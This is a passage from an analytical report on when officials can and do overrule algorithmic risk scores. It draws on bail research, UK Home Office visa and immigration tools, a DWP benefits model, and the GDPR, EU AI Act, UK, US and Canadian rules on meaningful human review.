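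Suppose half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and a judge considers being blamed for misconduct five times as bad as jailing someone. The judge then demands money whenever the risk is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the threshold doubles to 20%. Defendants with risks between 10% and 20% now go home without paying, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

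Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, find that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes them as citing scores selectively to justify harsh decisions.

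However, Albright's results rule out only the idea that recommendations work purely by informing judges about risk. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute, or because they thought it reflected what the public wanted. Demanding money also took slightly more effort than before, because judges had to give a reason once the recommendations were introduced. An agency that gets its recommendations from a software company, with no law behind them, might see a smaller effect. Protection from blame alone also does not obviously explain why judges had drifted back to money bail by 2016.

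### The same recommendation, followed less in some places

Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also compares Black and white defendants, which the 2025 version does not. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at about the same rate. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. With the recommendation in place, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The gap would still have been 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation and required money bail in all other cases, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

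Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges with many Black defendants changed their decisions less, not because individual judges treated the two groups differently. When Albright allows the response to the law to vary by judge, the difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant. For every additional ten points in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the response to the recommendation was about four points weaker.

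Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. The data don't test this, and the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for which counties are rural. City judges may have ignored the recommendation for reasons unrelated to race. Black defendants were still worse off, because they were more likely to appear before judges who ignored it. An agency could miss a gap like this if it checked only whether each official treated racial groups alike and did not also compare its offices.

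### Which judges improve on the algorithm

None of the Kentucky studies shows whether the judges' overrides were right. Angelova and colleagues address this question in the mid-Atlantic city, using the method that Rambjer later applied to Swedish employment offices. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so being stricter or more lenient than the city's grid does not by itself count against a judge.

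To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers extend the trend across judges, as Rambjer did across caseworkers. If judges who release 80% of the defendants below a given score see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%, the estimate for releasing everyone is 16%. This works because cases reach judges more or less at random. Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained person, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

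Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges could have achieved a lower misconduct rate by choosing whom to override at random. The researchers report the same shares in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted. In Sweden, where the model was weak, 20% of caseworkers did better than the model.

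The judges' results are unlikely to come from a poor understanding of the score, because all of them were trained in how the scoring worked and had the full list of facts behind it. The 10% who did better were much like the others in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

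The skilled judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, so their private information must have helped. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, which means the extra information mostly added noise.

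Some of this noise came from less skilled judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warning signs that the pretrial officer had noted. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, these judges also overreacted by detaining more low-risk people in unrelated cases. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic facts as far more important than the skilled judges did. The skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford to pay.

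Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as the defendant's finances when setting money bail. This is more specific than most advice about overrides, and a court could test it by training half of its judges first. But the survey doesn't show that the skilled judges did better because they asked about finances. They may be better at judging people, in which case teaching others to ask the same questions would help less.

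The judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law in this city lets them base bail decisions only on the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the judges weren't focusing on just one kind of misconduct.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

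In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing up front, and cash bail.

Randomising whether the judge sees the assessment is another way to deal with the missing outcomes, because it doesn't require knowing how any particular defendant would have behaved. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives 700 in each group a signature bond. Without the assessment, 140 of those 700 commit misconduct, and with it 120 do. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit misconduct on a signature bond. The judge with the assessment must therefore have set cash bail for 20 more of these people, and for 20 fewer of those who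 would not have committed misconduct.

The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found that the risk assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences.

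A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. It finds that seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following them every time would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide.

This seems to contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. The two studies covered different places and tools, and they also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm only to rank defendants and set the cutoff to match each judge's own release rate. The Wisconsin researchers evaluated the tool's recommendations with its own cutoffs. A tool can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its cutoffs are too cautious. The 2020 analysis suggests that these were, because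 it found the recommendations unnecessarily severe unless the county considers misconduct very harmful. A judge who overrides such a recommendation may be correcting the cutoff rather than the score.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on courts and concludes that predictive risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's larger change in money bail came from a score backed by a statute, and even there the effect on who was released from jail was small.

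### Judges are not caseworkers

Kentucky's judges are elected, and no manager reviews their overrides. They gave their two-word reasons to a pretrial officer who had no power over them, and continued to override about half of the recommendations. Caseworkers do have supervisors, and in Poland, where employment staff worried about what a supervisor would think, they changed 0.58% of results. A duty to give reasons that has only a small effect on judges might therefore stop caseworkers from disagreeing with the model at all.

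The pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city are more like caseworkers than the judges are. They may recommend overriding the algorithm only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. This may be because most of the permitted situations make a defendant look dangerous, but people who have to persuade a supervisor and fear blame for a release would also be likely to favour detention.

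Many officials have to explain their decisions to the person affected, whether or not they followed a model. Writing down why they departed from the score therefore adds less work for them than for a judge who otherwise explains nothing. They may also need to give a reason for agreeing with the score, which Kentucky's law never required of judges.

The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm depends on bail having one lawful purpose. Angelova and colleagues note that their method is harder to apply where decision-makers are allowed to pursue several aims, as in sentencing. Caseworkers are usually allowed to do so too. The Swedish advisers, for example, had to apply eligibility rules as well as judge people's prospects.

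Protection from blame could also work differently in other agencies. Kentucky's recommendation protected judges from blame for releasing defendants, the choice they most feared getting wrong. A default of investigating high-risk families, as in Allegheny County, adds to the pressure to investigate that staff already feel from fear of blame.

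## British visa and immigration cases, where disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Kentucky law requires judges to give a reason for overriding a recommended release. Software and office procedures can create the same kind of duty without a law. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used two systems that let staff disagree with the computer but gave them more work if they did.

### Green, amber and red visa applications

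The first system sorted visa applications. David Bolt, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes it in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). The Home Office handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, and from 2015 it used a "streaming tool" to decide how closely officers should look at each one. The tool was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the applicant, based partly on records of people who had broken the conditions of earlier visas. It rated each application green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). A red rating meant the application looked more likely to be refused, so it was partly a forecast of what the Home Office's own officers would do.

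The colour determined how much time an application got. The office in Croydon, south London, expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day, 35 amber, or 25 red, which is about 6 minutes for each green and 18 for each red. Amber and red applications also got extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Spending more time on riskier applications is sensible, and Bolt did not object to it.

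The colour also determined how much paperwork and checking followed a decision:

| Decision | Documents the officer had to keep | Manager's check |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a green | None | Not required |
| Refuse a green | Copies of those relevant to the decision | Required |
| Grant a red | Copies of those relevant to the decision | Required |
| Refuse a red | Copies of those relevant to the decision | Not required |

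Granting a green application was by far the easiest decision. The officer still had to write a note justifying it, but 13 of the Croydon notes that inspectors sampled used the same pasted paragraph, with slight variations. It included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low". Staff said they had been trained to tailor each note, but that local instructions were to use the template. To refuse a green application, an officer had to find the problem, write a refusal notice and copy the evidence, all within a quota that assumed six minutes per case. The quota made no allowance for photocopying, which Croydon's officers did themselves.

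### The inspector's warning

Bolt warned that confirmation bias could turn the tool into a "de facto decision-making tool". This bias is the tendency to notice evidence that fits a rating and overlook the rest, which Munro described in child protection staff. Bolt thought that quotas that were hard to meet could make it worse. The manager's checks could not detect the bias because they covered only officers who had gone against the colour rating. An officer who agreed with a wrong rating would not normally find out that it was wrong.

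Croydon's figures for January and February 2017 show that officers refused under 4% of 13,560 green visit visa applications but granted almost 49% of 6,421 red ones. They went against the colour in about 18% of these cases, though not every such decision was a disagreement, since a red rating was a warning and not a recommendation to refuse. Croydon had five managers to check these decisions, which numbered more than 3,600 over the two months. That is roughly 18 per manager per working day, on top of their other duties.

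Bolt did not measure confirmation bias, and a 96% grant rate for applications rated green could just mean that those applications were good. His best evidence comes from the managers, who told inspectors that the colour was only an indicator and sometimes seemed wrong. But when the inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

The Home Office missed a chance to test whether the rating itself affected decisions. Staff in Croydon recalled that someone once temporarily removed a question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. The office could have compared the refusal rate for these applications with the rate for similar ones when the question was in place. A higher rate would have shown that the rating had an effect, though not whether the cause was bias or the extra checks.

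The Home Office (2017) rejected the criticism. It replied that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour, but Bolt had not disputed that they were supposed to do this. It also said that a new checking system, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included a daily random check that would cover green applications that had been granted. This check is a real remedy, because an officer who knows that a manager may look at any decision has less reason to prefer the one that agrees with the colour.

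### The legal challenge

Bolt's recommendation concerned people who got visas too easily. The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove worried instead about people whom officers wrongly refused, and asked a court to declare the tool unlawful.

Nationality was a large part of the claimants' case. Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), an account from their side, says that people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and that officials treated their applications with more scepticism and refused them more often. The claimants argued that this was racial discrimination and broke the Equality Act.

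They also argued that officers suffered from confirmation bias, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). They pointed to the different success rates of red and green applications, which is weak evidence because an accurate tool would produce the same gap. They also cited Bolt. The blog says he found that the tool had become a de facto decision-making tool, but he had written only that there was a risk of this.

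Their third argument, that the tool created a vicious circle, is stronger. The Home Office counted refusals as adverse events and fed them back into the ratings. Suppose two countries each send 10,000 applicants, and 10% of the applications from each have a flaw that justifies refusal. One country starts out rated red and the other green. If the 18-minute check for red applicants finds 80% of the flaws and the 6-minute check for green applicants finds 30%, officers will refuse 800 applicants from the first country and 300 from the second. The first country now looks much riskier in the records, so its applicants stay red, even though no officer is biased and every refusal is correct. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because nobody learns how many flaws a longer check would have found in the green country's applications.

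No court ruled on any of this, because the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, before the case could be heard, as Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports. Government lawyers promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in a redesign, but said the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. By the end of 2022 the visa service was using a replacement called the Complexity Application Routing Solution.

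### A button that asks for a reason

The second Home Office system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps officials decide which migrants to take action on next. The Home Office says that staff wrote the system's rules and that the system does not learn from data. Each rule picks out people whose records meet certain conditions and recommends an action, rather than producing a risk score in the sense used so far. An official then clicks to accept the recommended action as appropriate or to reject it.

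Most of what outsiders know about the screen comes from training materials that the campaign group Privacy International obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features push officials towards accepting, especially when they face targets and backlogs.

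In the terms used earlier, this is a rule of reasons for departure, like Oregon's for officers who change an offender's risk level. Oregon's rule is in published regulations, where anyone can read and criticise it, whereas IPIC's is built into the tool's screen and became public through documents that the Home Office at first refused to release.

Asking officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation has an innocent explanation. If most recommendations are sound, it saves a lot of typing, and the reasons could help the Home Office correct its rules. Sweden's employment agency likewise required reasons only for some overrides. The time limits for changing a decision are harder to defend. If accepting is quicker than rejecting, hasty mistakes are more likely among acceptances, so officials should have longer to undo an acceptance.

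Migrants can't make up for an official's careless review. According to Privacy International, the Home Office does not tell them that IPIC exists or how it uses their data, which can include health records and location data from GPS tags. Home Office records have also listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A person wrongly recorded as having no right to stay might be able to correct the record in a minute, but she doesn't know there is anything to correct, so only the official can catch the error.

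### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's fullest public defence is in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the UK information regulator's ruling on a request for documents about IPIC. The Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that its user guides encourage staff to reject any action they consider inappropriate. It also checks a random sample of IPIC's data and rules every year.

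It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because the official must still enter the action in the main casework system. This is a good point against Privacy International, which compares only what the two buttons require. If the later entry takes several minutes, accepting may be as much work as rejecting. The Home Office has not published how long accepting or rejecting takes.

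The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC only recommends which case to deal with first, and that it does not use the tool for decisions on removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about deportations and bail conditions. Both could be right if IPIC suggests that someone's bail conditions are due for review without suggesting what they should be. But an official who clicks "accept" is agreeing that an action is appropriate, not just that the case should be opened.

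The regulator accepted the Home Office's description and let it keep the remaining passages secret. That decision settled only the dispute about disclosure, not whether IPIC complies with data protection law. In August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint about IPIC's compliance and about a tool for reviewing electronic tags, Computer Weekly reported. The regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome. Part of the legal question is whether the officials' review is meaningful, and the UK has had a statutory test for that since 2025.

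### What a daily quota does

Suppose an official works 450 minutes a day and has a quota of 70 recommendations to review. Reading a file properly takes 6 minutes. Accepting the recommendation then takes a few seconds, while rejecting it takes another 5 minutes because she has to write an explanation.

Reading all 70 files takes 420 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes, enough for six rejections. If 14 recommendations are wrong, she can't reject them all. She can accept eight that she knows are wrong, or she can accept about six others without reading them and use the time saved to write more rejections, though about one of those six will be wrong. With a quota of 60 she could reject up to 18, and with a quota of 75 she could reject none.

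The quota therefore limits how often she can overrule the system, even though her managers have set no target for rejections. She would probably start accepting recommendations she doubts well before she reached that limit, because each rejection takes five minutes and she would save them for the clearest errors. Her managers will then see a low rejection rate and may conclude that the recommendations are excellent.

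One remedy is to require a reason whether the official agrees or disagrees with the model. Agreeing would then no longer be quicker, but if each reason takes 5 minutes, each case takes 11 minutes and she can finish only 40 a day. With one-minute reasons she could finish 64, but short compulsory reasons tend to become boilerplate, as happened with the pasted notes in Croydon.

Another option is to ask for reasons on a random tenth of decisions, whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation, and to tell her which ones only after she has chosen. She would write about seven explanations a day, taking 35 minutes, which would bring the whole quota to 455 minutes, almost exactly her working day. Accepting and rejecting would take her the same time on average. But the Home Office would lose most of the explanations for rejections, which are the ones most likely to reveal a bad rule. A menu of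 common reasons that takes a few seconds to use would preserve some of that information.

Managers could also count each rejection as 1.8 cases, because it takes 11 minutes instead of 6. An official who dealt with 64 cases and rejected 13 of them would be credited with about 74 and meet her quota. The visa service similarly allowed three times as long for a red application as for a green one, but the extra time depended on the colour, so an officer who became suspicious of a green application got no more time to look into it.

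Time credit does not stop an official from accepting without reading, since she still gets full credit for a few seconds' work. She can be caught only by checks on accepted cases, such as the random checks the visa service introduced in 2017. Combining sampled reasons with such checks looks like the best option, because it addresses both the extra work of rejecting and the temptation not to read. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on IPIC, and none would help much if the quota left too little time to read the files.

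### Choosing whose benefits to review

In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model at an earlier stage, where it may be harder for anyone to disagree with it. The model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, to check for fraud and mistakes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* says the department has promised that a member of staff will always make the decision on a claim selected for review.

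That assurance doesn't establish whether anyone can overrule the selection. Sarah Healey, the department's top civil servant, said the model helps officials prioritise cases. This could equally mean that an official reviews each suggestion and may drop it, or that staff work through a list the model produces. The department's reported statements don't specify which.

The power would matter because a review is a burden even when it ends well. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. In the other 79%, the official can correctly close the case, but the claimant has already been through weeks of worry. The 21% figure covers reviews in general, and a good model could raise it. But the group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK, and deciding each review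 fairly would not correct that.

Claimants can't easily object, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't avoid them. A reasonable argument against letting staff change the list freely is that they could spare people they sympathise with and add people they distrust. A narrower power would avoid most of that risk. Before the department contacts anyone, officials could remove a claim for a recorded reason that the model may not take into account, such as a review last month that found nothing wrong. The department could check their decisions by leaving a random sample of the claims they would remove on the list.

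## What the law requires of the person who can overrule a model

Suppose a benefits officer reviews claims that a model has flagged as probably overpaid. Each flag comes with a recommendation to suspend the claimant's payments, and she can accept or reject it. She took a one-hour course on the software before she started, and she accepts 98% of the recommendations.

Whether an official's agency is breaking the law depends on where she works. In the EU and the UK, how data protection law applies depends on whether a person really made the decision. The EU's AI Act and the rules for federal agencies in the United States and Canada put duties on the agency that uses the tool, even if a person makes the final decision.

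### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Suspending someone's benefits has such an effect. An agency may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

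The officer's agency could answer that nothing is solely automated, because she decides. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't officially decided anything. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* explains that, after this ruling, an organisation can't escape Article 22 just by describing its system as an aid to human decisions.

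The German court that referred the case to the EU Court of Justice had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. An officer who accepts 98% of flags has a similar record, but she may not be drawing strongly on the flags, because she may be reading every file and finding the same overpayments herself.

Her agency could measure how much the flag affects her decisions by giving her 100 flagged files mixed with 100 others, without telling her which are which. If she suspends about 98 of the flagged claims, the flag makes little difference. If she suspends only 60, the flag accounts for about 38 of every 98 suspensions she makes when she can see it. Article 22 doesn't require this test, but its result would be much better evidence than her acceptance rate.

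SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since applied the ruling to an employment service that used its own model. It is less clear how far Article 22 covers a model that only selects people for a check, like the one the DWP was testing. In 2024 the Dutch minister responsible for tax asked the country's privacy regulator about tools that select tax returns and benefit applications, and the regulator replied in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A member of parliament then asked whether the SCHUFA ruling was stricter than the regulator's advice, according to a minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). In August 2025, 20 months after the SCHUFA ruling, the regulator urged the tax office to plan how it would test its selection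 tools against Article 22, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025).

The same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Uber has appealed. The case is of limited help with the benefits officer because the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL. But Mondaq reports that the Dutch regulator also said a human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome, which does apply to her.

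### How regulators recognise a real review

Joint guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2018 require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Dutch guidance is more detailed. The draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on research, the few relevant court decisions and the experience of the regulator's staff. Reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The final version, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not just the ones the algorithm used, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection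 Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports.

This amounts to a duty to look for private information, which protects claimants whose circumstances aren't in the model's data. But a review that is meaningful in law can still make decisions less accurate overall, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied used their extra information badly.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a draft test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the benefits officer should:

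- review the case at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data behind the decision.

She should do all this for every claimant before the suspension takes effect, and the agency should record how she was involved. A person who only enters data doesn't count, so Poland's caseworkers, who entered answers and almost never changed the profile, would probably not have counted.

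The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks as a form of human involvement, because nobody reviews the remaining decisions. This doesn't rule out the random checks that the UK visa service introduced in 2017, which are a way of supervising officers who have already looked at each case. Those checks can't replace the officer's own review.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts the manager's review as meaningful. It doesn't mention how often the manager agrees with the system, and the draft sets no maximum rate of agreement.

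The ICO came closer to addressing the 98% problem in 2019. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). This approach seems right because it makes a high rate of agreement a reason to ask for evidence. The agency would have to produce that evidence, and an hour's attendance at a course would contribute little.

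### What Britain changed in 2025

The ICO's draft interprets the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The Act's main provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. This counts against the agency that employs the benefits officer, because a risk score is a profile.

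But failing the test matters less in the UK than in the EU. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". If the officer's review is empty, the agency can usually carry on as long as it tells claimants about the automated decisions and lets them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

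Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The agency then needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract that calls for the decision. Whether the officer really reviews the file could therefore determine if a disability benefit system is lawful, while for a benefit that depends only on income, it mostly determines which safeguards the claimant gets.

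The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it. The benefits officer would therefore meet this standard even if she never opened a file.

With parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to decide whether a click counts as meaningful involvement.

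The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the ICO reason to want clearer rules. The ICO planned to finalise its guidance in the summer of 2026, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). The code was still to come in November 2026, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026).

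### Is one hour of training enough?

Data protection law deals with training indirectly, since a badly trained officer is less likely to carry out a real review. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates training directly in two articles.

Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to any AI system, however harmless. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still take into account what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened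 small firms, but the change also covers national benefits agencies.

Article 26 requires an agency that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits, and reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. A developer can sometimes argue that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it does only a minor preparatory task. But this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the officer's model does.

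The Omnibus did not reword Article 26, or Article 14, which covers the design of human oversight, but it delayed both:

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, including benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed systems for public authorities, already in use before December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

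If the officer works in the EU, only Article 4 of the AI Act applies to her training today. A one-hour course may well be enough, because it is a measure that supports AI literacy. The same course would be much harder to defend under Article 26, though the Act sets no required hours or test. If her agency doesn't change the software, it may have until August 2030 to meet Article 26.

The Omnibus adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the European Commission must write guidelines, and requires it to pay particular attention to local public authorities. Those guidelines could explain what training is "necessary". They would be more useful if they also required agencies to check what officers can do after a course, since some caseworkers in Douglas County still misunderstood the risk score they used after being trained.

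The main federal rule in the United States is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It covers federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a county hotline like Allegheny's. Its stricter requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who use it, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out*. The training must prepare operators to interpret the output and act on it, and the agency must provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum doesn't specify a length for the training or a passing score.

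Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and the shares vary widely. High-impact uses made up 59% of the 2025 inventory at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed two out of nearly 450. That seems low for an agency that deals with health and vulnerable children, even though the shares should differ because agencies do different work.

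Whether a tool counts as high-impact can depend on how the agency describes it. In 2024 HHS listed a tool for a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025 covers only extracting facts from the reports and checking that they are complete, and HHS decided that it wasn't high-impact. That decision is reasonable if the tool no longer ranks the reports. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

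The benefits officer's agency might likewise claim that its flags are not a principal basis for suspensions, because she reviews each one. She accepts 98% of them, which makes the claim hard to believe without other evidence. If the agency made the claim anyway, it would be using her review as a reason not to train her.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that assist an official as well as to those that decide alone. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. Training requirements rise with the level. At the second level, staff need documentation on how the system is designed and works. At the third, they must also complete training courses. At the fourth, the department must also repeat the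 courses and be able to verify that staff completed them.

Under Canada's directive, a wrongly suspended benefit might be a level-two matter if the agency can repay it within days, and level three if the claimant could lose her home before then. At level three the officer must complete a course, but the directive sets no minimum length, so a one-hour course might comply. Even at the strictest level, officers must attend training but don't have to show that they understood it.

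### Authority to depart from the model

Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to developers, who must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system. Article 26 covers whether the overseer's employer gives them the authority to do so.

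The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some doubt about whether they allow one-way overrides like the one in VioGén, where Spanish police can raise the risk level but not lower it. The Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén would probably qualify if its weighted form counts as AI. An officer who can't lower the level can't disregard the output in every situation. The ministry could reply that the rule is proportionate, because a woman can die if the level is too low, or that the officer isn't the person in charge of oversight. Both arguments are plausible, and the Act's wording doesn't settle the question.

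The Act has one specific rule for disagreements. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. When there are only two checkers, either one can block action by declining to confirm the match, even if the other confirms it. The rule doesn't prevent an agency from asking more people until two confirm the match. There is also a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the double check if it would be disproportionate.

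The officer's case comes out like this under the various rules:

| Rule | Her one-hour course | Her power to reject a flag |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No minimum, but poor training makes her review less likely to count | Without a real power to change the result, the decision is automated |
| EU AI Act | Article 4 is probably satisfied now, Article 26 doubtful later | She must be able to disregard the output, once the high-risk duties apply |
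| UK data protection law | Must cover the system's logic, limits and risks, under the ICO's draft | As in the EU, but an automated decision is easier to justify |
| US memorandum | Required if the tool is high-impact, with no minimum | Human oversight required, but no rule on whose view prevails |
| Canada's directive | Required at the top two levels, with no minimum | A person makes the final decision at the top two levels, while the system may decide alone at the lower two |

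None of these rules settles what happens when the officer rejects a flag and her supervisor restores it. Either person's decision meets the legal requirement for human authority, because the laws don't say that the authority must belong to the person who has read the file.

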